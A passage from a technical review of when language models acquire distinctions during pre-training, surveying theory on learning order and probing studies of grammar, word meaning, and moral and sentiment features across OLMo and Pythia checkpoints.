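a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a(t) is the component's size in the network's predictions at time t, a₀ is its starting size, and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped. It stays near a₀ for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half its final size at

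t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a starting size of 0.01 and τ = 1, a component of strength 4 reaches half its final size at about 0.75 time units, and one of strength 1 does so at about 2.3. At 0.75 time units, the weaker component has reached only about 4% of its final size, even though that final size is smaller.

The gap arises because the size of each update to W₁ depends on the weights in W₂, and vice versa, so a component that has hardly started to grow also grows slowly. Its growth rate is (2/τ)·a·(s − a). While a is tiny, a component of strength s = 4 grows four times as fast as one of strength s = 1, and its lead compounds.

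A shallow network, with only one matrix, lacks this feedback. Each component grows at a rate of (s − b)/τ, where b is its current size, so all components cover the same fraction of their remaining distance in the same time. In the example above, the two components would reach half size at 0.69 and 0.68 time units. The order of learning therefore depends on both the data and the network's depth.

In data with a tree-like structure, the broad distinctions usually have the strongest components, so the network separates animals from plants before birds from fish. The order depends on the strength of the components, not on breadth itself. Saxe and colleagues also construct data in which middle-level categories, such as birds and fish, differ so sharply that the middle level has the strongest components.

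A network that learns broad distinctions before finer ones makes temporary mistakes. After it has learned to separate animals from plants, but not birds from fish, it links flying with animals in general. Its predicted probability that a salmon can fly rises, then falls. Similarly, a language model might treat all unpleasant verbs alike before it separates "betrayed" from "buried". During that period, a moral probe could score well by detecting unpleasantness.

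A pattern can also be too weak for the network to learn at all. For a category hidden in random noise, Saxe and colleagues find that the outcome depends on a single quantity:

C = SNR · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

The category has Kₒ of the Nₒ items and K_f of the N_f properties, and SNR measures how far its properties stand out from the background. The network learns nothing of the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties can be learned (C is about 1.26), but one of 30 items and 30 properties cannot (C is about 0.71). A distinction that is rare in the data can therefore still be learned, as long as the words and contexts that express it consistently occur together.

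### From animals to words

The closest application to real text concerns word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with a simpler approximation and showed that the vectors then learn the components of this table:

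M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

P(i) is the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear near each other. M is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance would predict, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and −2 if they never do. A component of strength λ takes about (1/λ)·ln(λ/initial size) to emerge, so stronger components again emerge first.

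Karkada and colleagues trained both the simplified model and word2vec on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The two learned similar components in a similar order. The simplified model completed 65% of a standard set of analogies, and word2vec completed 68%. The words closest to word2vec's strongest component are names such as "jones" and "scott", which suggests biography. The next two components concern government and geography, and the eleventh concerns war. By the hundredth, the words have no obvious theme. The researchers list only seven of word2vec's 200 components. None of the seven is about morality or sentiment, which is unsurprising for an encyclopedia, and a collection of film reviews would probably give a different list.

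A distinction can also be spread over several components. Karkada and colleagues found that the difference between verb forms such as "went" and "going" is spread over a few strong components and many weak ones. As the model learned more components, this difference first became clearer, then noisier. Sentiment seems to be mixed in a similar way. *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (2016) describes a trained rotation of finished word vectors that moves sentiment into a small set of dimensions. A rotation doesn't change the distances between words, so the vectors already contained the sentiment information, but not along its own axis. A probe for such a distinction would improve gradually as the relevant components emerged, and the onset it measured would depend on all of them.

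Unlike word2vec, language models predict the next token. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) analyse this task using a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise, and they then subtract each column's average. "Excellent" and "terrible" have the same entry for any context that both follow, such as "The food was", and differ only for contexts that one follows and the other doesn't. Words on different topics, such as "penalty" and "appeal", share fewer contexts, so on this account a model should usually learn topic before sentiment.

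Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested the idea on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest component separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer trained on these sentences distinguished animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data and learned finer categories, such as things that live in water, between passes 40 and 200. On text from children's stories and Wikipedia, most single components had no clear meaning, but combinations of five to seven picked out groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months. Most of these groups were grammatical, perhaps because the contexts were at most six tokens long.

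Weighting patterns differently in the loss can remove the order in which a network learns them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show this for a simple classification problem in which half the classes have R examples each and the other half have one each. The components that separate the common classes have strength √R, those that separate the rare classes have strength 1, and the one that separates common from rare lies in between. With R = 10, the strengths are about 3.2, 1 and 2.3. If the loss gives less weight to the common examples, all the strengths become equal and the network learns all the components at once. Nobody has shown this for natural text, but the example shows that the order reflects how often patterns occur in the training data, not what they mean.

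Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain why broad categories tend to have strong components in ordinary text. They use WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree, so that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words closer together in the tree appear together more often. In their example of living things, the fitted value of M falls by about 70% with each step of distance. They prove that when M declines steadily in this way, the strongest components separate the largest branches and weaker ones separate smaller branches. They found the same pattern in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google. Both models were already trained, so the result concerns how strong the components are, not when they appeared. WordNet's tree of nouns is also little help in predicting where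 the contrast between "protect" and "humiliate" would fall.

### When a direction carries over to new sentences

These theories deal with whether a distinction is present. A transfer test asks for more, because the direction that separates kind from cruel motives must also separate, for example, deserving from undeserving recipients. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve a small model of how such directions line up during training. Its data vary in shape and colour. They compare the direction from circles to squares among red objects with the same direction among blue ones, and call the cosine of the angle between the two α. If α is 1, the directions are parallel. A probe trained on red objects then has an accuracy on blue ones of roughly

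accuracy ≈ Φ(α · d/2σ)

where d is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ is the spread of blue objects along the probe's direction, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If d/2σ is 2, accuracy is about 98% when α is 1, 88% when α is 0.6 and 66% when α is 0.2. The blue shapes are equally far apart in all three cases, so a probe trained on blue objects could do well in each.

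At the end of training, α depends on how far shape and colour interact:

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ is the strength of the interaction relative to the strength of shape itself in the inputs, and ν_y is the same ratio in what the network has to predict. α ends at 0.6 if both are 0.25, and the directions become parallel if either is zero. α can rise and fall before it settles. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained, it rose, fell and then levelled off well below 1.

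For moral language, this suggests a model could represent motive and target separately for some time before one probe works for both. It also means a later checkpoint won't necessarily do better on a transfer test. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports another kind of decline in a toy next-token model with eight classes, each combining a colour and a shape. The model first grouped its inputs by colour and shape, then gradually lost this grouping as it learned to treat the classes as unrelated labels.

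### Simple statistics first

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed a 124-million-parameter model through five training runs with different seeds and compared its predictions with those of n-gram models. A unigram model predicts a token only from how common it is, a bigram model also uses the previous token, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four. The language model's predictions were most similar to the unigram model's at around step 1,000, or 33 million tokens. Its predictions later came closest to the bigram model's, then the 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models'.

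The model's output changed accordingly. After 100 steps, 99.8% of its output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of its completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, or 330 million tokens, it could usually finish a sentence coherently. It learned common tokens earlier than rare ones. The five runs were most similar around the unigram stage and less similar as they approached the 5-gram stage. The timing of distinctions that depend on context may therefore vary more between training runs than the timing of single words.

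Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the Pythia models by a different method in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They generated nonsense text that had the same word frequencies as real text, or the same frequencies of word pairs, but no other structure, and measured how well each checkpoint predicted it. The loss on this text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256 (about 130 to 540 million tokens), earlier for text that matched single-word frequencies than for text that matched pairs. It then rose until about step 1,024, as the models' predictions came to depend on structure that the nonsense didn't have. Later it fell again, probably because the models could use the start of a passage to identify the kind of text. The random seed made very little difference.

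Chang and colleagues' models, trained with batches about 64 times smaller than Pythia's, reached the unigram stage after many fewer tokens than Pythia but more steps. The stage ended very early in both cases. OLMo-2 1B has the same batch size as Pythia, so it had probably moved past unigram statistics by step 1,000, its first checkpoint after the untrained network.

The pattern extends beyond language models. Refinetti and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity*, found that image classifiers first use average pixel values and correlations between pairs of pixels, and only later use more complex statistics. Belrose and colleagues edited pictures of one class, such as birds, to match the averages and correlations of another, such as trucks. At one point in training, a network assigned over 40% of the edited pictures to the second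 class, compared with 10% by chance. Belrose and colleagues also proved that n-gram frequencies are the equivalent of these averages and correlations for text.

Two further studies support the idea in transformers. *A Distributional Simplicity Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Transformers* reports that transformers trained on natural language learn simple interactions between words before more complex ones. *Context Staircase* (2026) tracked the word vectors of a 0.7-billion-parameter model trained on 36 billion tokens. At first, two words had similar vectors if similar tokens tended to follow them. Later, the vectors also reflected which tokens had appeared anywhere earlier in the text. This information could help separate "betrayed" from "greeted", since both verbs can come just before "the woman" but tend to appear in different stories.

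### Predictions for moral, sentiment and persona features

None of these papers applies its theory to moral or persona distinctions, so the predictions in this table are inferences from them.

| Distinction | If the strongest patterns come first | If the simplest statistics come first |
|---|---|---|
| Moral words ("betrayed", "greeted") | Early if moral words cluster in certain kinds of text, such as crime reports | Early, with common words before rare ones |
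| Sentiment words ("excellent", "terrible") | Early in a corpus full of reviews, later in an encyclopedia | Early, at about the same time as equally common moral words |
| Moral meaning in context (freeing an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner for a gift) | Late, unless many sentences share the same pattern | Late, after statistics of single words and pairs |
| Traits, such as malice | Depends on how consistently characters behave in the training text | Late, because a trait shows over several sentences |

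Under both accounts, models learn moral words before moral meaning in context, so finding that order doesn't show which account is right. The match between lexical floors and onsets in Reblitz-Richardson's data is also consistent with the idea that models learn simple statistics first.

Sentiment would be a better test. If the strength of patterns determines the order, adding many reviews to the training data should make sentiment appear earlier relative to moral words. If simplicity determines it, adding reviews should matter only as far as it makes sentiment words more common. Neither account clearly predicts when a model learns traits. A model might recognise a malicious character early from words such as "sneered", but only much later recognise one who behaves politely while planning a theft.

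### The gap between linear models and transformers

The exact results about strength don't yet apply to models like OLMo. Zhao and Thrampoulidis prove their result for a squared-error loss, whereas language models train on −log P. In their experiments with the usual loss, the strongest components still grew first, but they call the lack of a proof a significant gap. Their analysis also lets the vector for each context take any value, while a transformer has to compute it from the tokens. Finally, it assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, but OLMo-2 1B has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 100,000.

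The proofs also assume plain gradient descent, in which a weight moves further when its gradient is larger. Developers usually train language models with methods such as Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients and so evens out these differences. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) uses a small model of fact learning to examine an extreme case, in which every weight moves by the same amount and the sign of its gradient sets only the direction. How long the model takes to learn a fact then depends on which vectors represent the words, so the strength of a pattern in the data no longer determines the order of learning.

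Evidence from transformers themselves is mixed. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) tracked the singular values of the weights in four GPT-2 and Llama models and found that they settled at about the same time as the loss. This connects singular values to the course of training, but it doesn't identify what any component represents, and the paper's theory covers only a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) trained transformers on artificial documents generated from a set of topics. The amount of data they needed grew in proportion to the diversity of topics, as it would for an ideal statistical learner, whereas a method that recovers topics from the components of a co-occurrence table needs data that grows with the square of that diversity. At least in this setting, transformers extract more from their data than the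 component method does, so the strength of a component may be a poor guide to when a transformer learns it.

A larger problem for moral features is that none of these papers measures the strength of a moral component in a real corpus. Without that measurement, the theory can fit almost any order, because researchers can conclude afterward that a distinction that appeared early had a strong component and one that appeared late had a weak one. They could instead calculate M for the published OLMo training data, find the components that separate moral from neutral words, and use their strengths to predict in advance whether the moral contrast should appear before or after sentiment.

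## When grammar, topic and word meaning are learned

Researchers studied when language models learn grammar and topic for years before anyone did the same for moral features. Most found that models learn grammar early and factual knowledge later. Reblitz-Richardson's grammatical probe seems to contradict this, because it reached its threshold only at step 6,000, after the probes for moral verbs and sentiment. Much of the conflict arises because researchers use "grammar" for quite different tests.

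### The first studies

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained an LSTM language model on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They also trained separate networks, called taggers, to predict one property of the next word, such as its part of speech or its topic, meaning which of 100 Wikipedia articles it came from.

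They then used SVCCA to compare the language model's activations with each tagger's. SVCCA reduces both sets of activations to their main dimensions and finds the directions along which the two sets correlate most strongly. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, but even two language models that differed only in their starting weights scored at most about 0.64.

The language model's activations were most similar to the part-of-speech tagger's and least similar to the topic tagger's. Its similarity to the topic tagger also took the longest to stabilize. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the network at first discards the long-range context that topic depends on and later learns to keep more of it.

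They also trained ordinary classifiers on the activations. Accuracy barely changed as the model trained, so they concluded that classifiers are ineffective for studying how models learn. But they took their first measurement after a full pass through the data, or about 160,000 updates at 1,400 tokens per batch, and accuracy could have levelled off long before that.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, looked much earlier in training. They trained probes for nine tasks on 290 checkpoints of BERT, covering 2 million steps and five random seeds. Most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the tasks then diverged:

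- Part of speech and topic reached 90% of their final scores within about 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of training.
- Grammatical relations between words, and which expressions refer to the same thing, took about 100,000 steps.
- Recognition of names was still improving after 100,000 steps.
- Sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another, improved early and gained a little more after 100,000 steps.

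These steps are small, with 256 sentence pairs of at most 512 tokens each, so 10,000 steps cover at most 1.3 billion tokens, about as much text as 600 steps of Pythia or OLMo-2 1B. Accuracy on part of speech also started high, with probes on the untrained network already scoring over 60%.

The two studies disagree about when topic is learned. BERT can use a whole passage at once, while an LSTM has to carry the topic in its memory. The studies also use different measures. A probe can succeed even if topic takes up only a small part of the activations, while SVCCA compares the activations more broadly. Either difference could explain why topic appeared late in the LSTM, so that result is weak evidence that modern models learn topic late.

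The evidence that knowledge comes late is more consistent. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute most of BERT's continued improvement to knowledge about the world. They also describe two earlier probing studies, one of ALBERT in 2020 and one of RoBERTa in 2021 (Zeyu Liu and others, *Probing Across Time*). In both, performance improved faster on syntactic tasks than on world knowledge or reasoning, and the pattern held for training text from different domains. A plausible reason is that nearly every sentence has a subject and a verb, while a particular fact may appear only a few times in billions of tokens.

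### Word meaning at the two ends of the network

A language model's input embedding turns each token into the vector that the first layer receives. Its output matrix has one row per token, and the model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's row and the last layer's activation. The embeddings and output rows don't depend on context, so they show what the model has learned about single words.

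Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, followed these vectors through 339 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint, they compared the distances between pairs of words with people's ratings of how similar the words are. In Pythia, the match came close to its final level within 10,000 steps (21 billion tokens). The vectors grouped words by part of speech and verb class best at about 15% of training (45 billion tokens), and slightly less well after that. OLMo gave similar results, except that its part-of-speech grouping kept improving.

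The 100 most frequent words reached their final arrangement well before the next 100, and were the only ones to lose all trace of their random starting vectors. Late in training, the largest changes brought rare technical nouns closer to their plurals. Word frequency could therefore affect when a probe first detects a moral or sentiment feature. If the moral words in a test are rarer than the sentiment words, the moral feature may appear later for that reason alone.

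The output matrix develops even earlier. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the matrix's rows separate 35 broad categories from WordNet, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, median probe accuracy rose from 50% in the untrained network to 87% at the end of training. All 35 categories were readable by step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), and 33 improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. Word frequency and length couldn't account for the result.

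These categories are semantic but not evaluative. WordNet's category for feelings, for example, includes both joy and grief, so a model could learn it well without distinguishing good feelings from bad ones.

### Agreement between subject and verb

To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to match the verb to the plural "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. This requires more than word categories, so subject-verb agreement is a convenient test of grammar. Researchers can measure it in a model's activations or in its output.

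Probes detect subject-verb agreement earlier in training than tests of the model's output do. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues found that a probe could read the subject's number almost perfectly by step 512 (1.1 billion tokens), when the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Pythia-410M. The agreement probe improved fastest at around step 297, while the model's score on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, improved fastest at around step 1,414 (3 billion tokens).

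Part of the probe's early success may come from word cues. A classifier given only the last word before the verb gets the grammatical number right 85% of the time on Wang and colleagues' sentences. The probe reached 93% after roughly 1,000 steps.

The output may lag because the output matrix is not yet fully trained. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Multiplying the same activation by the finished model's output matrix makes "are" more likely. Across all the agreement examples, this replacement raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. However, accuracy fell to 57% when He and colleagues first rotated the finished matrix to line up with the current one, so the gain depends on how they compare the two matrices.

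Their training experiment is more direct evidence. They trained small models that differed in how fast the output matrix learned. When it learned faster, the gap between what a probe could read and what the model could express closed sooner, while the final losses differed by at most 0.06. They ran each setting only once, on a model with 31 million parameters. The result still suggests that estimates of when a model learns a distinction, if based on its early output, partly reflect how fast the output matrix learns.

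Wang and colleagues also measured when training puts pressure on a feature. They found the directions that a probe uses for, say, part of speech, and calculated what share of the loss gradient lies along them. The gradient shows which changes to the activations would most affect the model's predictions. For a probe with k directions in a d-dimensional layer, their measure is

engagement = log₂(share of the squared gradient along the k directions / (k/d))

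Fifteen random directions out of 1,024 would average a share of about 1.5%. If the part-of-speech directions had a 12% share, engagement would be about 3. The researchers then subtract the engagement for a control task with random labels.

This pressure usually peaked before the probe improved fastest, doing so for 11 of 12 lexical, grammatical and semantic properties in Pythia-410M and nine of 12 in Pythia-1B. But when Wang and colleagues dated the pressure by when half of it had accumulated, it came first for only four of the 12 properties in each model. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some of these peaks came after probe accuracy had levelled off, so an onset doesn't mark the end of learning, even for simple properties.

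### Full parses in 33 languages

In *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, Matsuda and Asahara tested grammar more broadly than agreement alone. At each of 24 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, they trained a small LoRA adapter to write out full parses, which give each word's part of speech and its relation to another word.

In English, the model first learned small, closed classes of words, such as determiners, pronouns and auxiliary verbs. Main verbs followed, then nouns, adjectives and adverbs, with proper nouns among the last. Of the relations between words, it learned subjects and simple modifiers first, then objects, and later subordinate clauses. Indirect objects, like "her" in "gave her the book", were unstable in 30 of the 33 languages, and clauses acting as subjects were unstable in 29.

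The order is fairly consistent across languages, but the adapter makes the dates hard to interpret. At each checkpoint, it is trained on 300,000 to 600,000 words of labelled text. The finished model parses Czech and Japanese with over 90% accuracy, although most of its training data came from DCLM-baseline, which keeps only documents identified as English, so some of that ability probably comes from the adapter's training. The dates therefore show when a checkpoint can quickly learn to parse, which may be earlier than when a simple probe could read the same structure.

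### Crosscoders

All these tests start with a property that the researcher has chosen. With crosscoders, researchers first find recurring patterns in the activations and then try to interpret them. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few features out of a large learned set. Features are hard to match across checkpoints when each checkpoint has its own autoencoder, so a crosscoder learns one set of features for several checkpoints at once.

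Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did this with three checkpoints of Pythia-1B. For a given token, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the activations at the three checkpoints. The crosscoder calculates

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + E₃x₃ + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + d_c

where f is a list of 16,384 feature values, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and x̂_c is the rebuilt activation for checkpoint c. Training minimises

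Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ‖D_c,i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Since f is shared, feature 500 stands for the same pattern at all three checkpoints. The length of its column in D_c shows how strongly it is present at checkpoint c. For example, a feature with lengths of 0, 0.4 and 1.1 is absent at the first checkpoint and grows over the next two.

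A feature can be present without affecting the task, so Bayazit and colleagues also estimated what each one contributes to agreement. They approximated how far the model would shift toward the wrong verb if the feature were set to zero, then divided that effect among the three checkpoints. Some of the results were:

| What the feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
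| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on particular words and word endings, and later it relied more on features that cover whole groups of words. Its accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed stable while the features continued to change.

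The figures for prepositions show when this feature mattered for agreement, so the model may have recognised prepositions before 4 billion tokens. The dates are also coarse, because a feature that first appears at the last checkpoint could have formed at any time between 4 and 286 billion tokens.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives finer dates, using 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features that weren't already in the untrained network began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the model's predictions mainly matched the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that depend on a wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

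Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity alone is a weak predictor of when a feature peaks.

Their most important result for dating when distinctions are learned is that most features changed direction sharply at around step 1,000, with the old and new directions nearly at right angles. A study that looks for a direction from the finished model in early checkpoints may therefore miss a distinction, because it could be present along a different direction. Training a new probe at every checkpoint avoids this problem.

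Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used sparse autoencoders to track semantic features across checkpoints, layers and model sizes. They found that features in several subject domains emerge at clear thresholds in training time and model size.

In the two crosscoder studies, Bayazit and colleagues selected features for their effect on grammatical agreement, and Ge and colleagues tested agreement, repeated sequences and keeping track of names. Neither group set out to find when moral or sentiment features appear. The same method could work for moral language if researchers selected features for their effect on a moral contrast, such as "protect" versus "humiliate".

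### Why grammar looks early in some studies and late in others

Converted to tokens, the dates for grammar and word meaning range from under 1 billion to 45 billion.

| Test | Model | Result | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's number, read by a probe | Pythia-410M | Fastest improvement | 0.6B | Wang and colleagues |
| Subject's number, read by a probe | Pythia-6.9B | Close to perfect | 1.1B | He and colleagues |
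| Word categories in the output matrix | Pythia-160M | All 35 readable | 2.1B | He and colleagues |
| Agreement in the model's output | Pythia-410M | Fastest improvement | 3.0B | Wang and colleagues |
| Agreement in the model's output | Pythia-1B | Above 90% | 4B | Bayazit and colleagues |
| Well-formed sentences, from averaged activations | OLMo-2 1B | Average accuracy of 70% | 12.6B | Reblitz-Richardson |
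| Part of speech in the input vectors | Pythia-12B | Peak | 45B | Papadimitriou and Prince |

Reblitz-Richardson's probe gives a late date because its test is unusually hard. A part-of-speech probe classifies one word at a time, and many words have the same tag nearly every time they appear. Reblitz-Richardson's probe has to separate "She handed the finished report" from "She handed finished the report". Both sentences contain the same words, so their input vectors have the same average, and any difference has to come from how later layers combine the words.

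Averaging makes this harder. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations for "She handed" are identical in both sentences, and if the error mainly affects the activations at one of the five words, only a fifth of that signal remains in the average. Averaging dilutes the signal from "betrayed" just as much, but "betrayed" and "greeted" have different vectors from the first layer on, so the probe has a larger difference to detect.

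The choice of threshold also affects the comparison. The grammatical probe levels off at about 77%, so a threshold of 70% is roughly three-quarters of the way from chance to its final accuracy. For the moral verbs, which level off at about 95%, it is less than halfway. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues count a task as learned at 90% of its final score. By that standard, the threshold would be 69% for grammar and about 86% for moral verbs, which the moral probe passed between steps 1,000 and 4,000. The moral verbs would still come first, but by a smaller margin.

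A fairer comparison would match tests of similar difficulty. The moral verbs are most comparable to the WordNet categories, because both depend on single words, and both are readable by about 2 billion tokens of training. Agreement and the contrast between "protect" and "humiliate" in new sentence patterns both depend on how words combine. Pythia's output handles agreement at 3 to 4 billion tokens, while accuracy on the moral contrast rises between 4 and 19 billion in OLMo-2 1B. These figures come from different models and measures, so they can't show which is learned first, but they don't support the idea that models learn morality before grammar.

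## When moral distinctions appear

In the most direct test of the order of learning, Reblitz-Richardson trained the same kind of probe on four sets of sentence pairs at each of 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. The probe for morally loaded words passed the 70% threshold first, followed by the probes for sentiment, context-dependent moral meaning, and grammar.

| Sentence pairs | Onset (step) | Tokens | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Lexical floor |
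|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 1,000 | 2.1B | 76.0% | 96.0% | 86% |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 4.2B | 79.0% | 97.6% | 80% |
| Moral meaning from context | 5,000 | 10.5B | 70.9% | 76.9% | 63% |
| Grammar | 6,000 | 12.6B | 71.7% | 77.4% | 59% |

(Accuracies are averages over the model's 16 layers. Those for moral meaning from context are also averages over four seeds.)

The sentence pairs and the accuracies at other checkpoints support the claim that the model separates two kinds of sentence sooner when single words are enough to distinguish them. This is narrower than the face-value reading, which is that the model learns about betrayal before it learns word order.

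### The sentence pairs

The sentiment and grammar sets have 210 pairs each. A sentiment pair swaps one adjective for its opposite. A grammar pair matches a correct sentence with one that has a local error, such as two words in the wrong order, a verb that doesn't agree with its subject or a misplaced auxiliary.

Reblitz-Richardson describes the 240 moral pairs as swaps of a single word too, like "betrayed" for "greeted". But the pool they come from also contains looser pairs, and *Output Dilution* gives these examples:

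- "She reported her company's illegal dumping to protect the community" against "She reported her company's quarterly earnings to the board".
- "Offering shelter to someone stranded in a storm, everyone helped" against "Offering directions to someone lost in a new city, everyone helped".

In the pair about the company, a probe could use "illegal", "dumping", "protect" or "community", so it doesn't have to rely on a single verb. The pair about the storm shows that the moral sentences include kind acts as well as cruel ones. The moral probe therefore detects whether a sentence is morally charged, not whether the act is right or wrong.

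The sentiment probe, by contrast, separates positive from negative, so the onsets for moral words and sentiment are hard to compare. A moral pair such as "rescued" and "betrayed" would more closely match the sentiment pair "excellent" and "terrible".

The pairs that test moral meaning from context do separate right from wrong. Each of the four constructions has 50 pairs, and a word-counting classifier does only slightly better than chance on any of them.

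| What varies | Example | Accuracy from word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Inviting a new colleague to lunch to make her feel "welcome" or "unwelcome" | 64% |
| Target | Offering a warm coat to a "shivering child" or a "bored heir" | 59% |
| Consequence | Holding on to savings to "provide for" children's education or "deprive" them of it | 61% |
| Role | Adding an amendment to "protect" whistleblowers from retaliation or "expose" them to it | 57% |

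These pairs were hard to write because at least 60% of the content words had to be the same on both sides, but changing the moral meaning usually takes several different words. Reblitz-Richardson went through about five rounds of rewriting to meet both requirements.

Some of the labels are also disputable. A judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner has still taken a bribe, but this counts as the moral version. If the dataset contains many such cases, no probe could score close to 100%, which may partly explain why accuracy levelled off at 77%.

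### How firm the order is

The onsets follow the order of the lexical floors exactly, which with four items would happen by chance one time in 24. Reblitz-Richardson also reports that a higher floor goes with a higher plateau. That holds between the two word-level sets and the other two, but not within either pair. Sentiment has a lower floor than the moral words but a slightly higher plateau, and the same is true of grammar compared with moral meaning from context.

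At onset, the moral probe was still 10 points below its lexical floor, and the sentiment probe was 1 point below its own. A list of words could therefore account for both results at those checkpoints. The context and grammar probes were 8 and 13 points above their floors at onset.

If each probe had to beat its own floor instead of a fixed 70%, moral words might not come first. The moral probe would pass at some point between steps 1,000 and 4,000, when its accuracy was about 94%, and the sentiment probe would pass after step 2,000. On the transfer test, moral meaning from context beats its word-count baseline of about 60% by step 2,000. But like the fixed threshold, this rule doesn't treat the four sets equally, because 86% is a much harder target than 60%.

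The gap between moral words and sentiment is also too small to rely on, since it is only one checkpoint on one seed. At step 1,000, the moral probe was only three to six points above the threshold, depending on the analysis, and the standard error on its 96 test sentences is up to about four points. With different test sentences, its onset could easily have been step 2,000, the same as sentiment's.

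The order of context and grammar is no more reliable, because context came after grammar with two of its four seeds. The study's statement that context always falls between sentiment and grammar is true of the averaged curve but not of every individual run.

One gap remains, between single words and combinations of words. Both word-level sets had their onsets by step 2,000, but no run of the context or grammar probes had one before step 4,000. This gap is not specific to morality, and it is what we would expect from the research on word statistics.

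### A sudden jump or a steady rise

According to Reblitz-Richardson, the moral and sentiment probes went from chance to their plateau within a single 1,000-step interval, whereas the context and grammar probes rose gradually. Reblitz-Richardson likens the first pattern to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly starts to handle new ones. If the comparison were right, it would suggest that models acquire word-level distinctions by a different process from the others.

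The study's own figures don't show a jump. Averaged over layers, the moral probe scored about 59% at step 0, 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000, and ended at about 95%. Less than 40% of the total rise came in the first 1,000 steps. The sentiment probe scored below 70% at step 1,000 and 79.0% at step 2,000, still almost 19 points short of its final accuracy.

A later study by Reblitz-Richardson adds more points to the curve. It used the same moral pairs but trained a separate probe for each of six moral themes. Mean accuracy rose quickly but steadily, from 51% at step 0 to 73% at step 1,000, 87% at step 2,000 and 97% at step 5,000.

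The score for context rises in a similar pattern but more slowly. On the transfer test, it had covered 43% of the distance to its plateau by step 2,000 and 85% by step 5,000. The moral-word probe's score had covered nearly 40% by step 1,000 and over 95% by step 4,000. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the model learned the word-level contrast about twice as fast. They don't suggest that it learned the contrast by a different process.

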